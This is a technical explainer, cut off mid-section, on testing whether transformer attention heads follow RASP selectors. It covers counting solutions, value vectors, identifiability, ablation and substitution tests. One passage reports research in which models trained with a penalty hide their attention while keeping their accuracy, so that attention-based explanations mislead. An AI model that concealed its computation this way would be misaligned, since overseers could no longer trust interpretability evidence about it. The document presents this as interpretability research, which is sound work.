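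A readable attention pattern can mislead in the same way as a single matrix. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets. Attending only to closing brackets doesn't help copy a string, but the model was still over 90% accurate. It didn't need attention, because each position's running vector already contains that position's bracket.

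### Two ways to count

The histogram task, which is to count how often each token occurs in the input, also has two quite different solutions. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) study both in *Counting in Small Transformers*, using models with one layer, one head and no position encoding.

In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens. The RASP program with a BOS token works this way, and the count can be determined from the weight on BOS. The MLP only has to read one number, so a single hidden neuron is enough.

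In inventory-based counting, attention just mixes all the tokens together, and the MLP has a neuron for every letter of the alphabet. On "abbc" with uniform attention, it works like this for the first b:

1. The head adds the average of the input, which is 1/4 a, 1/2 b and 1/4 c, to the position's own vector, b. The total for b is 3/2.
2. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its letter's total and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the b neuron remains active, with a value of 1/2.
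3. Multiplying by the length, 4, gives the count, 2.

Behrens and colleagues construct weights for both solutions and derive sizes at which each solution works perfectly. Let $T$ be the number of letters, $d$ the size of the token vectors and $p$ the number of hidden neurons.

| Solution | Attention | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-based, with BOS | Compares tokens, with or without softmax | $d \ge T$, $p \ge 1$ |
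| Relation-based, without BOS | Compares tokens, without softmax | $d \ge T$, $p \ge 1$ |
| Inventory-based | Can be the same for every input, for example uniform | $d \ge T$, $p \ge T$ |

The condition $d \ge T$ lets every letter have its own direction, but it isn't strictly necessary. Counts are whole numbers, so the model can still count correctly despite some overlap between letters. With softmax attention, $d$ can in theory be as small as roughly $\log_2 T$, because large logits suppress the overlap.

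Models trained on strings of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 largely followed these conditions. A model with a BOS token and only two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. When Behrens and colleagues fed its MLP artificial mixtures, the predicted count depended on the share of BOS in the mixture. Another model, with fixed attention weights and 64 hidden neurons, reached 100%. Its attention was the same for every input, about 0.16 on the current position and 0.09 on each of the others, so it would fail any comparison with a same-token selector.

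Heatmaps are harder to interpret for models with softmax attention but no BOS token. If such a model's head followed the same-token selector perfectly, each b in "abbc" would put a weight of 1/2 on each of the two b's, and the average would be b. Three b's would give the same average, so the count would be lost. These models came close to 100% accuracy only when both $d$ and $p$ were larger than the alphabet, which suggests inventory-based counting. Yet their attention was higher between equal tokens, so someone who looked only at the heatmap might conclude that attention did the counting.

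When a model has a BOS token and enough hidden neurons, both solutions are possible. Behrens and colleagues looked at the MLP weights of such models and found signs of both, but could not tell which one the models used or whether they combined them. The histogram model in the first RASP experiments probably met these conditions too, so its MLP may have done part of the counting even though its attention matched the program.

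### What a mismatch refutes

If the comparison is fair, the inputs are suitable, and neither single heads nor groups of heads match the selector, then the program does not correctly describe those heads. It may still compute the same outputs as the model, just as the stack program gives the right answers for a model with uniform attention. A different program for the same task may describe the model correctly.

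Many different programs can solve the same task. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer with different weights and architectures, all more than 96% accurate.

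They then tested whether they could tell from the models' internal vectors which models share a program. Their score is near 1 if two models are as similar to each other as to further variants of themselves, and near 0 if they are clearly less similar. It was high for models with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Such a test could help when attention patterns vary between seeds, because nobody has to guess the program first. So far, though, the score has been calibrated on models built to follow known programs.

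Different models can run different programs for the same task, but several explanations can also fit a single network, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible assignment of a candidate algorithm's steps to groups of neurons.

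They tested only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places. To count as a fit, the network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm predicted when they replaced the value of an intermediate step with its value from a different input. In a separate search, they found many parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, each with several valid interpretations.

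The networks Méloux and colleagues study contain no attention, and two binary inputs allow only four cases, so larger tasks may rule out more explanations. A RASP program also predicts where each head reads, which can eliminate some explanations that agree on everything else. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it, or require stricter criteria.

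Huang and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe their decompiled programs as the most direct evidence so far that transformers implement simple RASP programs. Most of the programs came from models that generalise to longer inputs. The bracket models of Wen and colleagues did not generalise well after standard training, so the two sets of results are compatible. The tasks also differ, since the decompiled bracket programs compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which is enough for one type of bracket but not for two.

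The decompiler might also fail on a model that solved the two-type task by uniform attention. That solution depends on normalisation to restore a signal that shrinks as the string gets longer, and the decompiler replaces the normalisation divisor with a constant. Decompiling the models trained with the extra loss term would be a good test, since they do better on long strings.

It therefore makes sense to test a model on longer inputs before interpreting a mismatch. If the model fails on them, it may not follow any short program. If it succeeds, a short program is more likely to exist, and the mismatch is a reason to look for a different one.

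## What does a matching pattern leave unknown about values and later layers?

An attention head adds the vector

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j \qquad \text{with} \qquad u_j = x_j W_{OV}$$

to the running vector at position $i$. A selector predicts only the weights $A_{ij}$, not the transformed values $u_j$ or what later layers do with $o_i$.

Here is the mirrored-position selector, `flip`, on "hey" with three different sequences of values:

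| Values | Values on "hey" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | h, e, y | y, e, h |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| the constant 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The attention pattern is the same whether the head moves indices or a constant. A later layer could use the indices as queries, but the constant is useless because an average of ones is 1 wherever the head attends. A head that moved only a constant could therefore match `flip` perfectly, even though changing its attention would have no effect on the model.

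Part of a trained head's output can be independent of its attention pattern. If all the transformed values share a part $c$, so that $u_j = c + r_j$, the head's output is $c + \sum_j A_{ij} r_j$, and only the second term depends on where the head attends.

A head can also move the letter and its index together in a single vector, which is why the decompiler of Huang and colleagues gives each first-layer head one aggregate for tokens and one for positions. Calling a head `aggregate(flip, tokens)` therefore implies that only the letter matters, and the attention pattern is no evidence for that.

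### Large weights on short vectors

A position can get most of a head's attention and still contribute little, if its transformed value is close to zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij} u_j \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Suppose position 0 of "hey" has these weights and lengths:

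| Key | Weight | Length of $u_j$ | Weight × length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 | 36% |
| e | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 27% |
| y | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 36% |

The selected weight of 0.80 looks like a good match for `flip`, but the y contributes no more to the output than the h does.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The rank correlation between weight and length was strongest for the separator token, at −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to get shorter vectors from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Earlier work had found that BERT puts a lot of attention on separators but that changing those weights doesn't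 affect its predictions of missing words. The short vectors explain how both can be true, and they support the idea that heads attend to the separator when no other token is relevant to them.

Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06). So if a selector picks out common words, the weights probably overstate how much BERT gets from them. Taking the lengths into account also let Kobayashi and colleagues recover more accurately which German word corresponds to which English word in a German-to-English translation model.

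A head may attend to a BOS token to count or to rest, and the lengths of its value vectors help to tell which. In the histogram program, the values are 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, so a head that counts this way should have a long vector at BOS and short ones at the letters. A head that rests on BOS should show the reverse. The lengths aren't conclusive, though, because a head could also count with a value of 0 at BOS and the same non-zero value for every letter.

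Vector lengths don't measure direction either. In the constant-value example, every vector has length 1, so multiplying by the lengths leaves the attention pattern unchanged. The head would pass this test too, although it moves no information about the positions it selects.

### Different weights with the same output

If a head's transformed values are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. The two patterns put weight on no common position, so their total variation distance is 1, but no later layer could use this head's output to tell them apart.

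Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that on long inputs such alternatives always exist. Suppose we add a change $\delta_j$ to each weight in a row. The output stays the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, u_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The transformed values of one head span at most $d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the size of its value vectors. The first condition therefore amounts to at most $d_v$ equations, and the second adds one more. With $n$ positions there are $n$ unknowns, so a non-zero solution must exist whenever

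$$n > d_v + 1$$

Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change in that direction can't make any of them negative. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, $d_v$ is 1 and $n$ is 3, the shortest length that guarantees alternative weights. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so alternatives always exist from 66 tokens on. At 128 tokens, the weights can change in at least 63 independent directions.

Different attention patterns can produce the same head output on shorter inputs too. For example, if a head moves only the letter's identity, its output on "hello" is the same whichever l it reads from.

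A row with all its weight on one position is an exception, and many selectors predict exactly such rows. With values 1, 2 and 3, an alternative to (0, 1, 0) has to produce 2 from the other values, which is possible because 2 lies between 1 and 3. The weights (1, 0, 0) are unique, because no mixture of 2 and 3 gives 1. Softmax always gives the other positions some weight, which leaves some room for change, but the alternatives may all be very close to the original pattern.

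Brunner and colleagues remove the ambiguity by defining effective attention, which drops the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. For the values 1, 2 and 3, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the effective attention (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These entries don't add up to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so one would have to apply the same operation to a target pattern before comparing the two. The resulting rows then agree if and only if they give the same head output.

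In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverge as inputs get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separators that ordinary attention has in the middle layers, which is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separators' vectors are short. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes efficient attention, a variant that also removes the ambiguity but keeps the weights a probability distribution.

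One objection to the proof is that it treats the weights as free numbers, whereas a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors therefore also affects whether the weights are identifiable. A head may be unable to produce an alternative set of weights that the proof allows.

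These points weaken the inference from where the head reads to the claim that the model needs this pattern. They don't cast doubt on where the head reads, because researchers record the weights directly. A selector is also a rule for all inputs, so an alternative selector has to give the same outputs on all of them, and whether one exists depends on the values. For example, reading from the current position and reading equally from its two neighbours give the same result when the head moves indices, except at the ends of the string, but different results on most strings when it moves letters.

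### From the head's output to the answer

Suppose a head has the `flip` pattern on "hey" and the model correctly outputs y at position 0. The table shows five ways the model could arrive at this answer. The numbers are contributions to y's lead over the next-best letter.

| The head's output is | This head | Opposing component | Everything else | Lead | Lead without this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
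| Used | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duplicated | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Cancelled by a component that reads it | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cancelled by an independent component | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The head's attention is the same in all five rows. In the fourth row, removing the head also stops the cancellation, so nothing changes. In the fifth, the opposing component still subtracts 5 without the head, so the lead disappears. This looks like the first row's result, although the model would do just as well with both components removed. Distinguishing the first and fifth rows requires removing both components together.

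The first step in finding out which case applies is to read the value-output matrix, $W_{OV}$. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the final running vector into output scores, the table $E\,W_{OV}\,U$ gives the direct effect of each letter the head reads on the score of each letter the model can output. If this table is 4 times the identity and the weights at position 0 are (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), the head adds 0.2 to the score of h, 0.6 to e and 3.2 to y. If the table is −4 times the identity, the same attention pattern lowers these scores by the same amounts. The corresponding table for positions, $P\,W_{OV}\,U$, shows whether the indices the head reads also affect the scores.

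It is best to subtract the row and column averages from these tables before looking for a diagonal, because two kinds of entry are easy to misread. An amount the head adds to every output score has no effect, because the final softmax removes it. An amount it adds whichever letter it reads is the shared part $c$, which doesn't depend on attention.

The tables cover only the direct path to the output, so the next step is to find out which later components use what the head writes. One can multiply $W_{OV}$ by a later head's query-key or value-output matrix, or by an MLP's input weights. If the product is close to zero for every letter and position, that component can't use those parts of the head's output. A large product shows only that it could use them. To test whether it does, one can replace the head's contribution with an average in that component's input and leave it unchanged everywhere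 else.

Huang and colleagues do this systematically when they prune. Their program for copying unique numbers keeps only the token aggregate of each head, so it doesn't need any indices the heads move. A scaled identity matrix connects the second head's output to the output scores. The program therefore specifies where the head reads, what it takes from that position, and how the model uses it. When none of their simple functions fits an MLP, they inspect which output tokens or query-key pairs get high scores because of it.

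A component missing from the pruned program may still have been active in the original model, because pruning can remove a head when another head supplies the same letter.

Finally, one can ablate the head's output, preferably by replacing it with its average over many inputs rather than with zero. If the head moves only a constant, as in the earlier example, setting its output to zero could damage the model, because later layers may have adapted to the constant. The head would then look important although its attention doesn't matter. Replacing the output with its average changes nothing in this case.

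If the head moves both letters and indices, ablating its whole output can't show which of them the model uses. But if the two occupy separate directions, one can average out each separately. If the model reverses strings using `aggregate(flip, tokens)`, averaging out the letter part should ruin the answers, and averaging out the index part should make no difference. These ablations change only what the head writes, so testing the pattern itself requires changing the attention weights.

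### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights reveal before RASP appeared. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They tested whether attention shows which input words are responsible for a prediction, not whether a head follows a selector.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the prediction. They tested text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets for a recurrent network, and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processed each word separately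 before the attention layer. They attribute the difference to the recurrent network mixing the words together before attention is applied, so that a weight on position 5 is not a weight on the fifth word alone.

A low correlation of this kind is evidence against treating "reads from position 2" as if it meant "uses the letter at position 2". It isn't evidence against the selector, which only specifies which positions a head reads from. In a transformer, this problem starts with the second layer. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT the original token usually remains the largest single contributor to the vector at its position, but its share shrinks with every layer.

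Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models. In one film review, the model attended to the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Moving nearly all the attention to "was" left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. There were exceptions. For patients whom a model had classified as diabetic, for example, moving attention away from a few telling words changed the prediction. This argument applies to selectors too, but only against the claim that the answer depends on the pattern.

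In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text without showing that any model would produce them. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce these weights. The objection is even stronger for selectors, because a set of unrelated patterns isn't a rival rule.

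Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. On all four datasets they tried, the new models performed about as well as the original, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between old and new attention averaged more than 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. However, when they used the two sets of weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately, the original weights were clearly more useful on three of the four datasets. On film reviews, the simpler model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights thus contained information about which words matter, even though the model could have performed about as well with others.

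They also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data. They wrote of the news data that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model with uniform attention does equally well, as with the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, good performance is no evidence that a selector is necessary, but a model trained in the ordinary way may still use one.

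Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment closest to the RASP setting in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained recurrent models to reverse sequences of up to 32 tokens and penalized them for attending to the mirrored position.

| Reversal model | Accuracy | Attention on the mirrored position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 94.1% |
| Strong penalty | 99.8% | 0.01% |
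| Uniform attention | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| No attention | 84.1% | 0% |

The penalised models reversed sequences almost perfectly while placing almost no attention where `flip` predicts it. In some, the attention was one or two positions off, because the recurrent network had already carried the token to a neighbouring position. In others, all the attention went to the first position. When Pruthi and colleagues switched attention off after training, a few of these models still beat the no-attention baseline, so attention can help a model learn without being necessary afterwards.

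When a model could not move information before the attention layer, it compensated for low weights with longer vectors, the reverse of the short vectors on BERT's separators. The penalty also worked on BERT. When the task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, the penalty reduced the highest attention from any head to gendered words from 99.7% to under 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at about 97%. With those words removed, accuracy was 95%.

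A mismatch with a selector therefore doesn't prove that information from the selected position is missing. In a transformer, earlier attention layers could have moved that information to other positions, as the recurrent network did here. First-layer heads don't have this problem, because each running vector still holds only its own token and position. Training also rewarded these models for hiding their attention, which ordinary training doesn't do.

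The dispute remains unresolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus around Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention provides at least "an" explanation. That seems too optimistic. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether attention maps count as mechanistic evidence at all, because they can look linguistically sensible when the underlying computation is unrelated to the relation they suggest. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says attention scores may be unable to identify explanations and that methods combining them with gradients generally do better.

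Much recent work uses attention as one part of an explanation and then checks the result. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the highest-attention sentences from legal cases to see whether the predictions change. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention into established explanation methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rates input tokens by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers, and reports that this is about as faithful as more complex techniques and uses 22% less memory.

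All of these concern input importance. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should care whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure that importance already exist. The objection doesn't apply to selectors, because a selector is a prediction about the attention weights themselves.

Both debates are about whether the model's behaviour depends on the pattern. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly examined classifiers. It tests models that generate text, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2, by shifting 16 to 24% of the attention and checking whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

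## What does replacing or editing the attention pattern add?

Two further tests change a head's attention weights but not its values. A substitution test replaces the learned pattern with the program's target pattern and checks whether the model's outputs stay the same. An editing test forces a pattern that the head would not produce on the given input and checks whether the outputs change as the program predicts.

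### Substituting the predicted pattern

The model runs normally up to the head's softmax. The experimenter then discards the weights $A_{ij}$, inserts the target weights $T_{ij}$ and lets the rest of the computation run. This changes the head's output at position $i$ by

$$\sum_j (T_{ij} - A_{ij})\, u_j$$

where $u_j$ are the transformed values. Suppose the reversal head has the weights (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) at position 0 of "hey" and adds 4 times each weight to the score of the letter it reads. The learned pattern then gives y a lead of 2.6 over e, and the target pattern, (0, 0, 1), gives it a lead of 4. The answer stays the same and the model becomes more confident.

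If a head's attention pattern closely matches the selector, replacing it with the selector can't change the head's output much. The change is at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two patterns times the largest distance between two transformed values, so a head with a TV of 0.01 will nearly always pass. The test is most useful for mediocre matches, where it shows whether the remaining difference affects the model's output.

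In the first layer of the reversal model, Weiss and colleagues found extra weight on the last position instead of uniform attention. Substituting uniform attention could help explain the extra weight. If the head computes the length from the share of attention on position 0, as the program does, the model may still reverse the string. If the head copies the index of the last position, then on "abcd" the second layer receives the average index, 1.5, instead of 3, and should read from the wrong place.

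A substitution can fail even when the program selects the right positions. Suppose a histogram head attends to exactly the positions the program predicts, but gives the BOS token twice the weight of each matching letter. With $k$ matching letters, the BOS weight is $2/(2+k)$, and the MLP has learned to turn that weight into the count $k$. The program's pattern gives BOS a weight of $1/(1+k)$, which the same MLP would turn into $2k$. After the substitution, the model would count four l's in "hello" instead of two.

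The outputs after the replacement are best compared with the original model's outputs, not with the correct answers. If a model was trained only on ten-letter strings, its head might read from position "9 minus the current index". Substituting `flip` would then correct the model's mistakes on eight-letter strings, so accuracy would go up even though the program doesn't correctly describe the model.

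Substituting one layer at a time also helps. With `flip` inserted in the second layer, the head no longer depends on the length, so the model could pass even if the program were wrong about the first layer.

### Forcing a pattern the model would not produce

On "abcd", the reversal model outputs "dcba", and position 0 reads from position 3. If we force position 0 to put all its weight on position 1, the model should output b at position 0, because the program outputs "bcba" when we make the same change to its selector.

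| What the head does | Output at position 0 after the edit |
|---|---|
| Moves the letter, and the model uses it | b |
| Moves the letter, but a second head does the same | b and d tie |
| Moves only a constant | d |
| Moves the letter, but the model ignores it | d |

Substituting `flip` would leave the output at d in all four cases. The edit produces b only if the head moves information about the selected position and later computation turns it into the answer. It therefore tests the two claims that the attention pattern alone can't support. In the second row, the experimenter has to edit both heads together to get a clear result. In a deeper model, the head could also move the index 1, which a later head could use to fetch the b.

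Redirecting the attention of each of the four positions in "abcd" to each of three others gives 12 edits. A head that the model ignores passes the substitution test perfectly but gets none of the 12 edits right.

Because the edit overwrites the learned pattern and bypasses the query-key matrix, it doesn't show where the head normally attends or how it selects that position. An interchange intervention can test how the head selects a position. It replaces an intermediate result in one run of the model with the corresponding result from a run on a different input. For example, one can record the first-layer head's output at position 0 of a two-letter string and insert it at position 0 of "abcd". In the program, this corresponds to setting `length` to 2 at that position. The query becomes 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the model should again output b, but this time the second-layer head must use its own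 queries and keys to attend to position 1.

The usual score for such experiments is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interventions after which the network and the proposed model produce the same output.

### Python programs in place of attention heads

Hayes and colleagues ran substitution tests on whole language models. They recorded the attention patterns of all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on simple short stories. For each head, they showed another language model examples of the patterns and asked it to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix. The second model could revise the function once, after seeing where the function's predictions were best and worst. Producing the whole library of functions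 cost about $150.

These functions are more flexible than RASP selectors because they can return unequal weights and use outside tools such as a grammatical parser. A program can therefore predict where a head attends without describing how the model finds those positions.

Hayes and colleagues then searched the whole library for the best program for each head. The last column below shows the approximate share of attention in the wrong place, calculated from the mean intersection-over-union (IoU).

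| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the best program | Misplaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 144 | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | 12% |

BERT's heads were harder to predict, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to BERT attending in both directions. The exact values are uncertain because the paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama (61% and 67%) without explaining the difference.

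For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for another head. A few general rules therefore seem to fit many heads, and a high score doesn't mean that a program captures what is particular to a head. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fit many heads. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention, but not with a rule that always picks the first token, so it isn't clear how much the more elaborate programs add.

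For the substitution test, they replaced the heads' attention patterns with those of the best programs, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which rises as its predictions get worse. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. Perplexity rose less for programs with a higher IoU, as expected from the limit on the change in a head's output.

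Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce performance on six question-answering benchmarks. However, each benchmark had only 200 questions. At an accuracy of around 50%, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

### Heads that pass because the model doesn't need them

Hayes and colleagues also ran two controls on the same heads in the same order. In the first, they replaced each head with a program from a different category, such as a syntactic program for a first-token head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. In the second, they set the heads' outputs to zero. This was less harmful than using the wrong programs but worse than using the right ones in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, zeroing the heads was no worse than using the right programs until about a quarter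 of the heads had been zeroed.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced in TinyLlama mostly attended to a single token and contributed little. That would explain all three results. Suppose a head attends to the BOS token and its transformed value there is zero. A program that predicts attention to BOS leaves the head's output at zero, and so does deleting the head. But a wrong program makes the head attend to ordinary words and add vectors that later layers don't normally receive from it. The right program then looks far better than the wrong one, although the head does nothing useful.

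If a model can do without a head, a selector can pass the substitution test for that head even if it doesn't match the head's attention pattern. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) gives an extreme example from a small model that learns to fill in missing matrix entries. Early in training, when the model only copies its input, forcing uniform attention on all its heads left the error on the missing entries at 0.2236. The uniform selector would therefore pass for every head at that stage, and so would many other selectors.

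On the question-answering benchmarks, deleting heads gave nearly the same results as replacing them with programs, for up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. So in these two models, the benchmarks may not need many of the 30–40% of heads that Hayes and colleagues could replace without a clear loss. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs preserve something useful, at least in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

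Even there, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages would be a fairer control than replacing them with zero, because any attention pattern keeps the constant part of a head's output.

A stricter control replaces the learned pattern with the head's average pattern over many inputs. If the average works as well as the program, the experiment hasn't confirmed the part of the program that depends on the text. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced attention matrices in pretrained models with constant ones, beginning with the heads that seemed to depend least on the input. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained a language model with 124 million parameters and, halfway through, fixed the patterns of the 25% of heads whose attention varied least. Perplexity at the end of training was only 0.77% higher than with ordinary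 attention.

That number isn't comparable with Hayes and colleagues' 16%, because Li and colleagues kept training their model, so it could adapt to the fixed patterns. Li and colleagues also tried fixed patterns with random preferences for certain positions and distances. With up to 25% of heads replaced, these did only slightly worse than the average patterns. Retraining after a substitution can therefore hide that the inserted pattern is wrong.

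### Simplified bracket models on new inputs

A replacement can also work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using 20 types of brackets nested up to ten levels deep. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer, using three random seeds. The models were perfect on bracket structures seen in training, nearly perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

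Most of the bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained did not follow the stack-like selector, but these models appeared to. Their first layer attended broadly, with extra weight on the start token, and their second layer attended mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket. The two sets of models differed in size and in the languages they learned, so the results don't conflict.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head in three ways:

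- **One-hot attention.** All the weight goes to the key with the highest score.
- **Fewer dimensions.** The keys and queries keep only the few directions in which they vary most.
- **Clusters.** The nearest of a small number of typical vectors replaces each key and each query.

They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and simplified attention patterns, and how often the original and simplified models made the same prediction.

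The model with one-hot attention agreed closely with the original on both familiar and new structures, but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original head sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but put too much weight on others, and one-hot attention removed this error. Measuring only accuracy could therefore make the simplification look faithful even though it hides the cause of the original model's mistakes.

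One-hot attention still uses the model's own scores to choose the position, so it tests only whether the head needs its smaller weights. Testing whether the stack program picks the right bracket would require replacing the model's choice with the bracket that the program selects.

The other two simplifications failed earlier. With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar structures but often differed on new ones. The new structures were usually longer, but when Friedman and colleagues tested short and long strings separately, the gap also appeared on strings about as long as the familiar ones. The simplified keys and queries seemed to capture a bracket's exact depth less well than whether that depth was odd or even. On short new strings, the simplified head often attended to an earlier bracket that was an even number of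 positions from the correct one.

The same happened in larger models that Friedman and colleagues trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one head, which appeared to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in programming languages the model was not trained on. Judging a head by its simplified version can therefore underestimate how well the head generalises.

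### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

An edit can put the model into a state that never occurs on real inputs. Editing the attention pattern is less likely to do this than adding an arbitrary vector, because the head's output is still a weighted average of values from the current input. If the edit puts all the weight on one position, the output is the value at that position.

Editing the attention pattern can still produce an unusual state. If the reversal head moves both the letter and its index, redirecting position 0 of "abcd" to position 1 gives it the letter b and the index 1. In a normal four-letter string, position 0 always receives the index 3. An MLP that never received this combination in training might respond unexpectedly, so a failed edit would not necessarily mean that the model ignores the letter.

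*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce internal states that differ from those produced by natural inputs. Some of the differences are harmless because the next layers don't respond to them. Others activate what the paper calls hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

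One example is a small network with three hidden units that distinguishes class A from class B. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit and leave the third at zero. Shifting the B inputs by the average difference between the classes makes the network classify them as A. For one of the two shifted B inputs, only the third unit is active, so the new answer comes from a pathway that natural inputs never use, even though the experiment seems to have found the direction that the network uses.

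The side effects of an edit can also depend on context. In an extension of the example, the edited network gives the expected answer when another input is below 0.75, but switches to a third class when that input is higher. The unedited network would not switch below 1. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the intervention moved the internal vectors from their natural distribution.

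For the reversal model, one can compare the edited vector at position 0 of "abcd" with the vectors at position 0 of ordinary four-letter strings that end in b. It also helps to use a gentler edit, which copies position 2's row of attention weights to position 0. Position 2 of "abcd" already reads from position 1, so the copied row makes the desired change while keeping the head's usual small weights on other positions.

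Interchange interventions have another weakness when the experimenter has to search for the variable inside the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies alignment maps, functions that translate a network's internal vectors into the variables of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. The models couldn't do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the alignment map.

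Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this, but then the result depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly. Editing an attention pattern requires no such map, because its rows and columns correspond to positions. The problem returns if someone fits a map to find `length` in the running vector, and the same search in an untrained network is then a necessary control.

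### A minimum set of controls

Suppose a head passes the substitution test. The table shows four possible reasons and how deletion and a wrong selector distinguish them.

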